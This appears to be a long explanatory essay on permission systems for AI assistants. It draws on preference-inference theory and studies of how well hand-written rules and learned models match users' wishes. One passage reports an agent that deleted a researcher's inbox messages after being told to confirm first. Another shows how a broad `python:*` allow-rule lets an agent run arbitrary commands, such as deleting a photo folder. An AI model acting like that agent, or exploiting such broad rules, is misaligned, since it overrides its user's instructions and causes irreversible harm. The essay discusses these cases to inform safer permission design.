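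OpenAI's Model Spec is the public description of how the company wants its GPT models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation.

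The Spec limits how a model may act on its understanding of what a user wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rules out both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and may raise such points with her, for example by suggesting that she might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

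On this approach, an assistant that doubts whether the traveller's tap reflects her considered wishes should tell her that a domestic flight doesn't need a passport number, and ask whether she still wants to send it. The assistant's prediction about her considered judgement gives it a reason to ask, but her answer decides whether the number is sent. This answers the charge of paternalism reasonably well when there is time for a conversation, but it helps less when an assistant makes hundreds of requests a day and cannot discuss each one.

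The Spec also describes intended behaviour more than current behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

### Why the same choices fit many wishes

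All these positions except the pure choice theory require separating a person's wishes from her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choices alone do not determine how to separate them.

They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy π gives the action she takes in each situation. Her reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, according to how much she wants it. Her planner *D* turns wishes into actions, and includes all her biases, habits and slips. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce what she does:

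*D*(*R*) = π

An observer sees a person's choices (π) and wants to know their wishes (*R*), but doesn't know the planner (*D*) that turns wishes into choices. For any reward function, some planner produces π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the wishes are. At least three absurd explanations therefore fit any log of permission decisions.

| Her wishes | How she decides |
|---|---|
| She does not care about any request | She follows a fixed habit that ignores her wishes |
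| She wants exactly what she chose every time | She always picks what she wants most |
| She wants the opposite of what she chose every time | She always picks what she wants least |

In many fields, researchers choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and show that this preference fails here:

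1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit can run one on the other and recover the policy. The shortest program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. A programmer can construct each of the three absurd pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code. For the second row of the table, the program gives an action a score of 1 if it is what she does and 0 otherwise.
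3. The absurd pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. A realistic pair needs more information, such as how strongly a default influences this person and for which kinds of data. It is therefore probably longer.

The last step is a conjecture, supported by evidence that human error is complicated. In one cited experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such details.

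Even if a researcher could exclude the three absurd pairs, simplicity would not distinguish the realistic pair from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and errs in the opposite way. Changing two signs turns one pair into the other, so their programs are nearly the same length.

More observations of the same kind do not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. A model can predict every tap correctly and still have no information about which taps were mistakes.

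Everyday guesses about other people's wishes still have value despite the theorem. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgments often match. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and a learning system needs some too.

Machine-learning researchers often assume "noisy rationality", meaning that people usually choose the better option and otherwise err at random. This assumption works well for occasional slips, because random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but it works badly for habits. If a user approves the same unwanted request every morning, a model built on this assumption will classify the request as one she wants.

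### Platforms that learn from impulsive choices

Online platforms have faced a version of this problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. A well-meaning host may mistake this behaviour for a preference and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping he would take it away.

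In one mathematical model, a user watches a stream of items. If an item appeals to her impulsive side, she moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, her thoughtful side decides whether to stay. Her thoughtful side also decides whether to open the platform. The platform's goal is to make her happy, but it has data only on how long she stays.

Suppose a user wants ten videos on average. Each of those is worth 2 units to her, later ones are worth nothing, and watching any video takes 1 unit of her time. If each video has a probability *i* of triggering her impulse to continue, she watches *i*/(1 − *i*) extra videos on average after she has had enough.

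| Probability of impulse (*i*) | Average videos per session | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to resist, sessions lengthen and she gains less from them. In the last row, a session's net benefit to her would be negative, so she stops opening the platform. A platform that measures only session length would record steady improvement until she suddenly left. Another user, who wants 19 videos and has no impulses, would also watch 19 on average, but with a net benefit of 19 instead of 1.

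Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that platforms should ignore behaviour. A host can safely refill the salad, and the foods that people eat against their own wishes differ from guest to guest. Similarly, a user's approvals may reflect her wishes well for calendar requests but badly for requests to send documents, so a designer should not discount them all equally.

The comparison is limited because Kleinberg and colleagues offer a theory of media use, not permissions. They also decide at the outset to treat the thoughtful side's preferences as the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Permissions are also harder than the crisps example because a guest can see that the bowl is full again, but a user may never again see a request that the assistant has learned to grant without asking.

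### Two users with the same log

Suppose Nora's assistant makes 100 requests. If she reviewed them calmly and with the facts, she would refuse 20 and allow 80. In daily use she approves most requests by habit, including 15 of the 20 she would refuse on review, and she hastily refuses 2 of the other 80.

| | She would allow on review | She would refuse on review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in the log | 78 | 15 | 93 |
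| Refused in the log | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The log contains 93 approvals and 7 refusals. A model that copies every decision matches Nora's considered judgement on 83 of the 100 requests (78 approvals and 5 refusals). It grants 15 of the 20 requests she would not want granted, a wrongful grant rate of 75%.

Omar's assistant makes the same 100 requests, and he gives the same answers as Nora. But on review, Omar would stand by all his answers and refuse only those 7 requests, so the same model matches his considered judgement on every request. The next table shows the number of requests on which each of three policies agrees with the log and with each user's considered judgement.

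| Policy | The log | Nora on review | Omar on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the log | 100 | 83 | 100 |
| Allow everything | 93 | 80 | 93 |
| Follow Nora's considered judgement | 83 | 100 | 83 |

A policy that copies Nora's log gets only three more requests right than one that allows everything. If a researcher tested the policies against her log, the one that follows her considered judgement would come last, ten points behind the one that allows everything. Tests against logged choices can therefore penalise a model that correctly identifies what a user wants.

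Correcting for habit risks paternalism. If a designer assumes that all users resemble Nora, the system will refuse 15 requests that Omar wants and grant 2 that he doesn't.

Nora and Omar are only two of the possibilities. On review, the user might allow or refuse each of the 100 requests, which gives 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets of considered wishes. Any of these sets could fit the log, depending on which mistakes the user made.

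### Evidence that could separate them

A designer could learn more by asking Nora and Omar about their decisions afterwards, or by watching whether they later undo them. But their answers are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to answers as much as to taps. To use this evidence, the designer must assume that people err less in some conditions than in others, for example when they have time and know the facts. That assumption is plausible, but the designer cannot confirm it from the log.

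#### Delayed review

A week later, the designer could show each user some of the requests they approved and ask whether they would approve them again. If the designer picks 10 of the 93 approvals at random, Omar will say yes to all of them. There is an 84% chance that Nora will say no to at least one, and a 98% chance if the designer picks 20. A short review can therefore show that a user's log contains unwanted approvals, but a longer one is needed to find out which kinds of request they involve.

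By the time Nora reviews her approvals, the flight is already booked, so she may disown some that she would give again if refusing meant losing the ticket. She may also judge by the outcome and condemn a sensible approval because the site later had a breach. If the review is a long list, she may click through it as quickly as she clicked through the prompts. If it covers only approvals, it will leave out her two hasty refusals.

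#### Informed re-asking

The designer could instead repeat a request with the missing facts, for example that a domestic flight doesn't need a passport number. If Nora changes her answer and Omar doesn't, that suggests she had misunderstood the request and he hadn't. But someone has to choose which facts to mention, and a one-sided choice can produce the answer the designer expects. Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their minds after hearing an argument, and people who accept a model's decision after reading its reasons may be doing the same. The designer could test how much the presentation matters by showing some users the case for sharing first and others the case against first. Verdicts that stay the same either way are better evidence of a considered wish.

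#### Regret reports

Users can also report, unprompted, accesses they wish they had refused. Reporting takes some effort, so these reports probably reflect real dissatisfaction. But Nora can regret only what she notices, and most unwanted data sharing has no visible effect. If she notices a fifth of her 15 unwanted approvals and reports them all, the designer receives three reports and may conclude that the other twelve were fine. People can also keep using a product they regret using. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that the people who publicly announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. A designer who discounts complaints from people who keep approving would therefore miss users like Nora.

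#### Revocations

Withdrawing a standing permission has consequences, so it is stronger evidence of a user's wishes than an answer to a question. If Nora opens her settings and stops the assistant from sending documents to travel sites, the designer has good reason to doubt her earlier approvals of that kind. But she may only be tidying up after her trip, or reacting to a news story about a different company. Her wishes may also have changed since she gave those approvals, in which case they weren't mistakes at the time.

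A permission that nobody revokes is weak evidence of what the user wants, because leaving it in place is the default. A designer could test whether the user wants it by suspending it and seeing whether they restore it. Omar would probably restore the ones he uses. Nora might not bother, or she might restore them all out of the same habit that led her to grant them.

Delayed review probably overstates how much a user would refuse, because the user gives up nothing by refusing at that point. Regret reports and revocations tend to understate it, because they depend on the user noticing a problem and acting on it. If Nora rejects 18 of her past approvals on review but complains about only 3, the number she doesn't want is probably between 3 and 18.

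## How well do people write their own permission rules?

People often write permission rules that are too broad for the cases they later meet, or that postpone the decision. The evidence suggests that these problems come more from unforeseen cases, coarse rule languages and the effort of writing narrower rules than from people misreporting what they want.

### The argument from the privacy paradox

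A sceptic about hand-written policies could argue as follows:

1. What people say about privacy is a poor guide to what they do.
2. A hand-written policy consists of things its author says about privacy.
3. What people do shows what they want.
4. A policy is faithful only if it decides requests as its author wants.
5. Hand-written policies are therefore not reliably faithful.

Premise 3 is doubtful because shoppers in the gift-card experiment chose differently depending on which card they started with. If a user's tap conflicts with her rule, the tap may be the mistake.

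The argument is weakest in the step from premise 1 to premise 2. Most of the research behind premise 1 measures general concern about privacy, while a rule covers a particular type of data, recipient or action. The weak correlation between general concern and disclosure is therefore poor evidence of how well a rule such as "never send my passport number to a hotel" predicts its author's choices.

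Being specific does not remove the gap entirely. Norberg's participants disclosed more than they had said they would, even though both questions concerned the same items. In Yan's study, participants first said how a simulated assistant should handle some example actions, then supervised it through a day that included them. In 56 cases, the assistant asked permission for an action that went beyond its task and that the participant had earlier marked "never". Participants approved 24 of them (43%), even though a whole session took only about 11 minutes. The share is probably lower among users in general, because the 56 cases exclude participants whose standing rule had already blocked the action.

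If people exaggerate their concern for privacy, their rules should be too strict, and most errors should be wrongful refusals. But in an experiment on location sharing, only around half of the mismatches between people's settings and their wishes came from settings that withheld a location the person would have been comfortable sharing. In the rest, the settings shared a location the person would have wanted withheld, which exaggerated concern can't explain.

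### Location-sharing rules at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied these errors long before language-model assistants existed. *Understanding and Capturing People's Privacy Policies in a Mobile Social Networking Application* (Sadeh, Hong and colleagues, 2008) describes PeopleFinder, an application that let phone and laptop users share their locations with friends, family and colleagues. Users wrote rules about who could see their location. The researchers measured how often those rules matched the users' later judgements of real requests, and found that a model that learned from such judgements matched them more often.

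The rules and the later judgements are both statements by the same person, so a gap between what people say and what they do cannot explain the rules' errors. People had to imagine future requests when they wrote the rules, but had a specific request in front of them when they judged it. The model also had this advantage, because it learned from judgements of actual requests.

Some errors occur because the rule language can't express what the user wants, however carefully they write. Benisch, Kelley and Sadeh tracked 30 people for a week and asked them each day which groups they would have allowed to see their locations. Most had fairly complex preferences, and settings that could express more distinctions matched those preferences significantly better.

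A longer study at Carnegie Mellon recorded the locations of 27 people over three weeks, for more than 7,500 hours in total. Their willingness to share their location depended on the time of day, the day of the week and the place. The researchers calculated the best possible policy for each person in each rule language instead of asking people to write rules, so any remaining errors were due to the language alone. They concluded that the location-sharing apps of the time may have failed to catch on because their settings were too limited to express what people wanted.

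In a hypothetical example, a colleague asks for a user's location 100 times. Fifty requests come during working hours, and the user is at the office for 40 of them. The other 50 come outside working hours, and she is at the office for 5 of them. She wants to share her location only when she is at the office during working hours, which covers 40 of the 100 requests.

| What a rule can mention | Her best rule | Wrongful grants | Wrongful refusals | Accuracy |
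|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Refuse the colleague | 0 | 40 | 60% |
| Person and time | Allow in working hours | 10 | 0 | 90% |
| Person and place | Allow at the office | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Person, time and place | Allow at the office in working hours | 0 | 0 | 100% |

With the simplest language, she gets 40 requests wrong even if she is honest, careful and can foresee every request.

The three-week study did not penalize policies for wrongly withholding a location, because participants said this bothered them little. An assistant's user would probably mind more, since a wrongful refusal can stop a booking halfway. Richer languages also take more work to use. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Smullen, Feng and colleagues, 2020) treats the choice of mobile app settings as a trade-off between accuracy and the burden on the user.

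### Rules for a programming agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run commands on the user's computer. Users can write allow-rules that approve commands in advance, so they don't have to approve the same command each time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule as of June 2026. The company also gives two percentages for rules that allow nearly anything, 5% and "another 43%", but does not state what they are percentages of.

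The meaning of the combined 48% depends heavily on its denominator, which is missing. If it is a share of the users who wrote rules, about 24% of active users have a rule that allows nearly anything. If it is a share of all active users, about 97% of those who wrote rules have such a rule. It could also be a share of the rules themselves, in which case the number of affected users is unknown.

A rule can allow nearly anything without appearing to. Suppose a programmer is tired of approving test runs and writes `python:*`, which approves any command beginning with `python`. She has `python run_tests.py` in mind. But Python is an interpreter, a program that carries out whatever instructions it receives, so the rule also approves this command:

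`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/ana/photos')"`

A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` also allows a Python command that deletes a folder of photos. A separate rule against the usual delete command, `rm`, would not stop it, because the command begins with `python`. The agent could also write a new Python script and run it. The rule checks only the program's name, so allowing the interpreter lets the agent run any program that the user's account can run.

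Even a rule that approves only `python run_tests.py` can allow more than it appears to, because an agent that may edit that file can change what the command does.

In auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions, Anthropic sets aside rules known to have this effect. They include unrestricted access to the command line, wildcard rules for interpreters such as Python, Node and Ruby, and package-manager commands that run scripts. The company describes its list as best-effort. If the tool's maker cannot be sure its list is complete, an ordinary user is unlikely to recognise every such rule.

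The broad rules counted in these figures are not necessarily mistakes, since some programmers may understand what `python:*` allows and accept the risk to avoid interruptions. Anthropic published the numbers while making its own automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in showing that hand-written rules offer weak protection. Still, the rules err towards allowing too much, whereas exaggerated privacy concern would make them too strict.

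### Rules for everyday tasks

Yan tested written rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 actions, and the other 7, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks. One group approved or refused each action, and another left some decisions to a model. The 35 people in the third group first wrote a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

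The 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. The table covers the 7 unrequired actions for each rule-writer.

| Rule | Actions covered | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

The rule-writers blocked 40% of these actions, while the people who decided on each action individually blocked 60%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment, but found a similar difference when excluding them. The rule-writers also blocked less than the group helped by a model, though that result was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

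Most of the weakness came from answers to prompts. Rule-writers approved 67% of the actions they were prompted about that weren't required, while people who decided on every action individually approved 40%. The experiment doesn't show why, and the two groups did not see exactly the same mix of actions.

The study measures over-permissioning more directly than it measures wrongful grants. For example, all 31 rule-writers who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm the flight approved it. The task didn't require the call, but they may well have wanted it. Still, compared with help from a model, writing rules didn't detectably improve how well outcomes matched participants' own earlier answers. No participant's real money or data was at stake.

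Choosing "ask" was often sensible because the categories were coarse. "Spend money," for example, covered both an airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass she had not. Before writing their rules, participants judged two examples from each category. In 66 of 140 cases they gave the two examples different answers, so neither "allow" nor "never" could fit both, and in 53 of those 66 cases they wrote an "ask" rule.

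Coarseness was only one reason. Every private-data action in the simulated day went beyond the tasks, so "never" would have blocked them all without obstructing anything useful. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, while 23 chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". Participants didn't know which requests would come. Across all categories, they answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both in 22 cases, but chose the matching rule in only 11 of them. People may hesitate to commit to a rule for cases they haven't seen, even after giving two clear answers.

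Their caution had some basis, since the "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. The rules did not clearly save effort either. They reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. Including the time to write the rules, participants spent 129 seconds on permissions instead of 142, but this difference could be due to chance. Yan expects the saving to grow with longer use, because the user writes the rules only once.

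### How a rule system for agents works

Sharma and Grossman's access control system, AC4A, has a finer rule language that would help with mixed categories. Each application describes its resources as a tree, and permission for a branch covers everything beneath it. Permission to read the 2026 calendar therefore includes June and every day in it. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means January of every year.

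Suppose an agent tries to read a calendar from 1 January to 15 February 2026:

1. AC4A intercepts the call before it reaches the calendar.
2. A "permission function" supplied by the calendar application translates the call into the permissions it needs. It may list the 46 days exactly or round up to the whole of January and February.
3. AC4A goes through the user's permissions for the same action, here reading, and subtracts what each one covers from what the call needs.
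4. If nothing remains, the call goes ahead. Otherwise AC4A blocks it and shows the user what is missing.

How precisely a user can set permissions therefore depends on how precise the application is. If she grants January and the first 15 days of February but the function rounds up to whole months, AC4A blocks the call because she hasn't granted the rest of February. To allow the call, she has to grant more than the agent needs.

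A function that reports less access than a call needs is more dangerous. If it reports only January when the call also reads part of February, the agent sees days the user never gave it access to, and AC4A cannot independently detect this. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these translation functions the most significant practical limitation of their system. Michael and Roesner do not count AC4A's enforcement as deterministic (certain to treat the same case the same way each time), because application makers supply the functions and could use AI inside them.

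Permissions also last until someone removes them. A user who lets the agent change one appointment on 29 June has also let it later delete another appointment on that date. If she grants permission for October and then for all of 2026, withdrawing the October permission changes nothing, because the 2026 permission still covers that month. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate their system on a game and a flight booking but do not test whether users write good permissions with it.

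### Policies drafted by a language model

Six of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, including AC4A, let users write permissions in plain language. If a language model drafts the formal version, users don't have to learn a notation, but the draft may not match what they meant.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) tested a language model on 372 policies. When the model drafted them directly, fewer than one in six were fully correct. Most often it produced no usable policy for a valid requirement, which a user would notice. Its other errors were harder to see. It wrote all the needed refusal rules in 3 of 8 cases and included a needed ownership condition in only 2 of 5. For example, if a shop's customers may cancel their own orders, a policy without the ownership condition lets any customer cancel anyone's. A system that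 split the drafting into steps got 7 of 8 and 5 of 5 right on the same tests, though these counts are very small.

A user may also overlook a difference of a few characters. In an example from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), a model asked to let developers read project files might grant `project-*` instead of `project-data/*`, which would also let them read a folder called `project-salaries`. Hand-written policies are hard to check for the same reason, according to the paper, which recommends showing people a readable summary of the requests a policy allows and refuses.

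Another method has a second language model compare each drafted rule with the original sentence. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), this check caught 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had planted. Real drafting errors were harder to find. Combined with conventional checks, the same model sent 75 of 714 sentences to a human reviewer and caught 26 of 31 errors. Adding another checking model reduced the number of missed errors from 5 to 4.

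These tests measure whether a draft matches a written requirement, but not whether the requirement matches what its author wants. For example, a perfect translation of "never send my passport to a booking site" would still stop the assistant from buying the ticket to Tokyo that the traveller wants.

### What rules do well

A rule enforced by separate software can hold even when the agent misbehaves. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Her instruction was text for the agent to interpret, and nothing prevented it from ignoring her. Sharma and Grossman's system, by contrast, blocks a call that lacks permission, whether a malicious website or the agent's own mistake caused it.

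Enforcing a rule still depends on matching its words to the right software calls. Yan built a language-model classifier to do this for plain-language categories and used it to simulate "never" rules. The classifier let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have stopped, so even a user who wrote exactly the right rule would have had incomplete protection. It also stopped 4% of the tools that the rules should have left alone.

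Rules are also predictable, so a user can tell what the agent may do before it starts work. Twelve of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey enforce rules deterministically, but none of those twelve both requires little work from the user and has a formally defined rule language.

A user can inspect a rule and change it. AC4A's log records which permission allowed each access, so a user who sees that her agent has read her August appointments can find the rule that allowed it. Commercial agents usually let people revise their permissions, but most research proposals include little about revision. This is a serious omission when users cannot foresee every request as they write their first rules.

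## Can a model learn permissions from a person's past decisions?

A model can predict most of a person's answers to permission requests once it has some of that person's earlier answers. Without them, its predictions are much worse and can be less accurate than a rule that gives everyone the same answer. The main evidence comes from a 2016 field study of Android phones and a 2025 paper about an imaginary AI assistant. In both, participants' answers had no effect on what any app or assistant received, so the models learned what people say they would allow.

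### Asking once on a phone

When a user first answers an app's request for a type of data, recent versions of Android apply that answer to the app's later requests for the same data, even if the circumstances are very different. For example, a user may share her location with an app to use a location feature, and the app may later read it for advertising.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) measured how often a person's first answer to a permission request matches what they want later. In February and March 2016, 131 people used phones with a modified version of Android for an average of 32 days each. Apps on these phones requested sensitive data about once every six seconds. Roughly once a day, the phone picked a request that had just happened and asked the participant whether they would have allowed it. Participants answered 4,224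 of these questions and said they would have refused the request in 60% of cases.

The questions were about real apps on the participants' own phones, which makes them more realistic than survey questions about imaginary cases. But participants knew that refusing would not block anything. Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledge that people might refuse less often if refusing could break an app.

The researchers compared each person's first answer about an app and a type of data with that person's later answers about the same pair. For the median participant, the first answer matched the later answers 84.6% of the time.

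That figure combines two kinds of people. About 53% of participants refused either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests, and the researchers call them Defaulters. The remaining 47%, the Contextuals, gave more varied answers, which depended partly on whether the app was visible when it made the request. The first answer predicted later ones well for Defaulters (93.3%) but poorly for Contextuals (64.5%).

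### Adding context and behaviour

To do better, the researchers trained a classifier on three kinds of information:

- **The request:** the type of data, the time of day and whether the app was visible.
- **The user's general behaviour:** habits that the phone could observe without asking, such as how she locked her screen, how long she spent on calls and what share of the websites she visited used encryption.
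- **The user's earlier answers:** how often she had refused similar requests. Requests counted as similar if they involved the same type of data and the same visibility, and either came from the same app or occurred while the same app was in the foreground.

The table gives each method's median accuracy. Installation-time permissions allow everything, so they are right exactly when a rule that refuses everything is wrong. The second row can therefore be calculated from the first.

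| Method | All participants | Contextuals | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at installation, then allow everything | 25.0% | 44.1% | 6.0% |
| Refuse everything | 75.0% | 55.9% | 94.0% |
| Ask on first use | 84.6% | 64.5% | 93.3% |
| Classifier with request and behaviour | 83.9% | 69.5% | 95.9% |
| Classifier with request and earlier answers | 92.2% | 75.5% | 99.2% |

The user's earlier answers helped the classifier most. When it used them, it wrongly granted access in 4.2% of decisions, compared with 10% for asking on first use. The requesting app's visibility and the app in the foreground also helped, but the requesting app's name did not. Wijesekera and colleagues explain this through contextual integrity. In their account, people judge an app's role more than the app itself, and a map app that is guiding the user plays a different role from the same app running unseen.

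This version of the classifier used an average of 24 prompts per person, compared with 12 for asking on first use. The researchers therefore tried training it with fewer prompts. They started with other people's answers, then added the new user's answer to the first request of each kind. After 12 prompts, the median accuracy was 96.8%.

The median accuracy of 96.8% mostly reflects Defaulters, who make up more than half of the participants. Defaulters are easy to predict because each one nearly always allows or nearly always refuses requests. Once the model learns which, repeating that answer is right at least 90% of the time. For Contextuals, the new method made 43% fewer errors than asking on first use, which puts its accuracy at about 80%.

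Wijesekera and colleagues also tested whether behaviour could replace prompts altogether. They trained a classifier on 130 people and used it to predict the remaining person's answers from the request and that person's habits. It scored 75% overall, 56% for Contextuals and 93% for Defaulters. They call this a threefold improvement over installation-time permissions, but refusing every request would have scored almost exactly the same overall and for each group. The result gives no evidence that screen-locking or browsing habits reveal what a new user would allow.

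Predictions from a person's own answers stayed accurate over several weeks. A version of the classifier that updated after each new answer correctly predicted 93.8% of the answers in the most recent fifth of the data. An assistant would need this stability because it would judge new requests using decisions made weeks earlier.

### Privacy profiles

Liu, Lin, Sadeh and colleagues grouped phone users with similar preferences into privacy profiles and used the profiles to predict whether a person would allow an app's request. In a later field study, a "privacy assistant" recommended settings to each user based on their profile and an automated analysis of the app's code.

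Profiles need little information about each person because the rest comes from the group. But a recommended setting covers all of an app's future requests for a type of data, so it would suit a Defaulter better than a Contextual, who might share her location with a map app when it is visible but not when it is hidden.

Wijesekera and colleagues, who were proposing a rival system, criticise the data behind the profiles. People in the original dataset had chosen to install a permission-control tool, so they probably cared more about privacy than most. The original researchers had also removed cases where someone refused a permission and later allowed it for the same app. Such reversals are common, and removing them probably makes a model look more accurate.

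The original method also left 10% of decisions to the user. Wijesekera and colleagues calculate from an earlier field study that this would mean a prompt every three minutes. It would mean one every minute at the rate of requests in their own study.

### A survey about an assistant in 2049

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to AI agents. Phone classifiers deal with a short list of data types, but an agent keeps encountering new ones, so the model has to handle data nobody has asked about before.

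The researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants, and discarded two invalid responses. Participants imagined that it was 2049 and that they were training a personal assistant called MIRA, which would learn their preferences and manage permissions for them. In one task, the user asks for a weekend plan in San Francisco that includes surfing. The participant then decides whether a weather app may have the trip dates and whether a local search tool may have the content of the user's emails. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reproduces some of the study's wording.

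Participants had four possible answers for each piece of data. They could agree or refuse to share it, and either make that answer permanent ("always share" or "never share") or have the assistant ask again next time.

The 65 tasks came from eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. Together they involved 21 tools and 142 types of data. Each participant answered 20 permission questions, most of them about several pieces of data. Five of the 20 questions included data that the researchers had planted and that the task did not need.

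The study's design should have made participants careful. The researchers began by asking about their privacy concerns to make them think about privacy, and warned them at every permission question that the assistant or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

### Sharing more than the task needs

Participants still shared a lot of unnecessary data. 97% did so at least once, and 91.1% withheld something a task needed at least once. Nobody's choices matched what the tasks needed on every item, and fewer than a fifth of participants matched it on at least 90% of items.

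People were more careful with data they recognised as sensitive. They withheld social security numbers in about 46% of the cases where a task needed them, but shared the name of their online workspace in 89% of the cases where the task didn't need it. Some refusals to share needed data were reasonable. For example, participants often withheld a child's name, and Wu and colleagues note that an invented name would sometimes have worked as well.

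The researchers also asked participants which data they thought a task needed. The table shows how often participants agreed to share, counting both kinds of "yes".

| | Participant thought the task needed it | Participant thought the task didn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| Task needed it | 89% | 67% |
| Task didn't need it | 78% | 38% |

Participants shared unnecessary data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it, and 38% of the time when they recognised that it didn't. The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who spot unnecessary data may be more cautious in general. Still, the difference suggests that many people approved sharing only because they misunderstood what the task needed. Others seem not to mind sharing data that a task doesn't need.

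When the researchers designed the tasks, they decided which data each one needed, with help from a language model. Another designer might have classified some items differently.

### How the prediction model works

Wu and colleagues built two models and then combined them. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

#### Learning from similar people

The first model uses collaborative filtering, which film sites use to recommend what similar viewers enjoyed. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each request. Most cells are empty because each person has answered only some requests, and the model predicts the missing answers.

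The researchers used a version called LightGCN, which works in four steps:

1. It represents users and requests as points in a network, and connects them according to the users' known answers.
2. It gives each point a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. It repeatedly averages each point's numbers with those of the points it is connected to. Two users who gave the same answers therefore end up with similar numbers, and so do two requests that the same people allowed.
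4. It multiplies the user's numbers by the request's numbers, position by position, and adds up the results. A high total predicts "allow".

In an invented example with two numbers per point, the traveller's point is (0.9, 0.2). The point for sending her travel dates to a booking site is (0.8, 0.5), so that request scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. The point for sending her passport number to a hotel is (−0.3, 0.6), so that request scores −0.15. With a threshold of 0.4, the model would allow the first request and refuse the second.

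The researchers set the threshold so that the wrongful grant rate equalled the wrongful refusal rate.

This method cannot judge a type of data that nobody in the network has answered about, because the new point has no connections.

#### Learning from the user's own history

The second model is OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model. It uses in-context learning, meaning it picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without further training. The prompt assigns it the role of a permission assistant and lists the user's age range, education and gender, how they use AI, how much they care about privacy, and their earlier decisions. Each decision comes with the task, the data and the tool that requested it. The model then outputs a prediction of whether the user would allow a new request, with a confidence level.

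A language model can handle a new type of data by relating its description to earlier examples. If the traveller has refused to share her passport number, the model can predict that she would probably also refuse to share her driving licence number.

#### Combining the two

The hybrid adds the predictions from collaborative filtering to the language model's prompt as if they were further examples of decisions. For example, the prompt might include a refusal of the tax tool's request for a social security number, even though the user has never answered that request.

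The prompt includes only confident predictions, which cover 35% of requests. Including all of them made the hybrid less accurate. The language model also tended to follow the predictions in its prompt when they were wrong, so a mistake about similar people can lead it to misjudge the user.

### How accurate it was

The researchers tested the models on 7,563 answers from 181 participants. They divided each participant's questions into five parts, predicted the answers in one part from the other four, and repeated this for each part.

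| Model | Accuracy | Wrongful grant rate | Wrongful refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 83.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Language model with the user's history | 84.4% | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Hybrid | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Combining the models helped only a little. The hybrid beat the language model by 0.7 percentage points, about as much as results varied between rounds of testing.

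Participants had allowed 5,244 of the requests and refused 2,319. Based on its error rates, the hybrid correctly allowed about 4,468 requests and wrongly refused about 776. It correctly refused about 1,967 and wrongly allowed about 352, or about one in seven of the requests that participants wanted to refuse.

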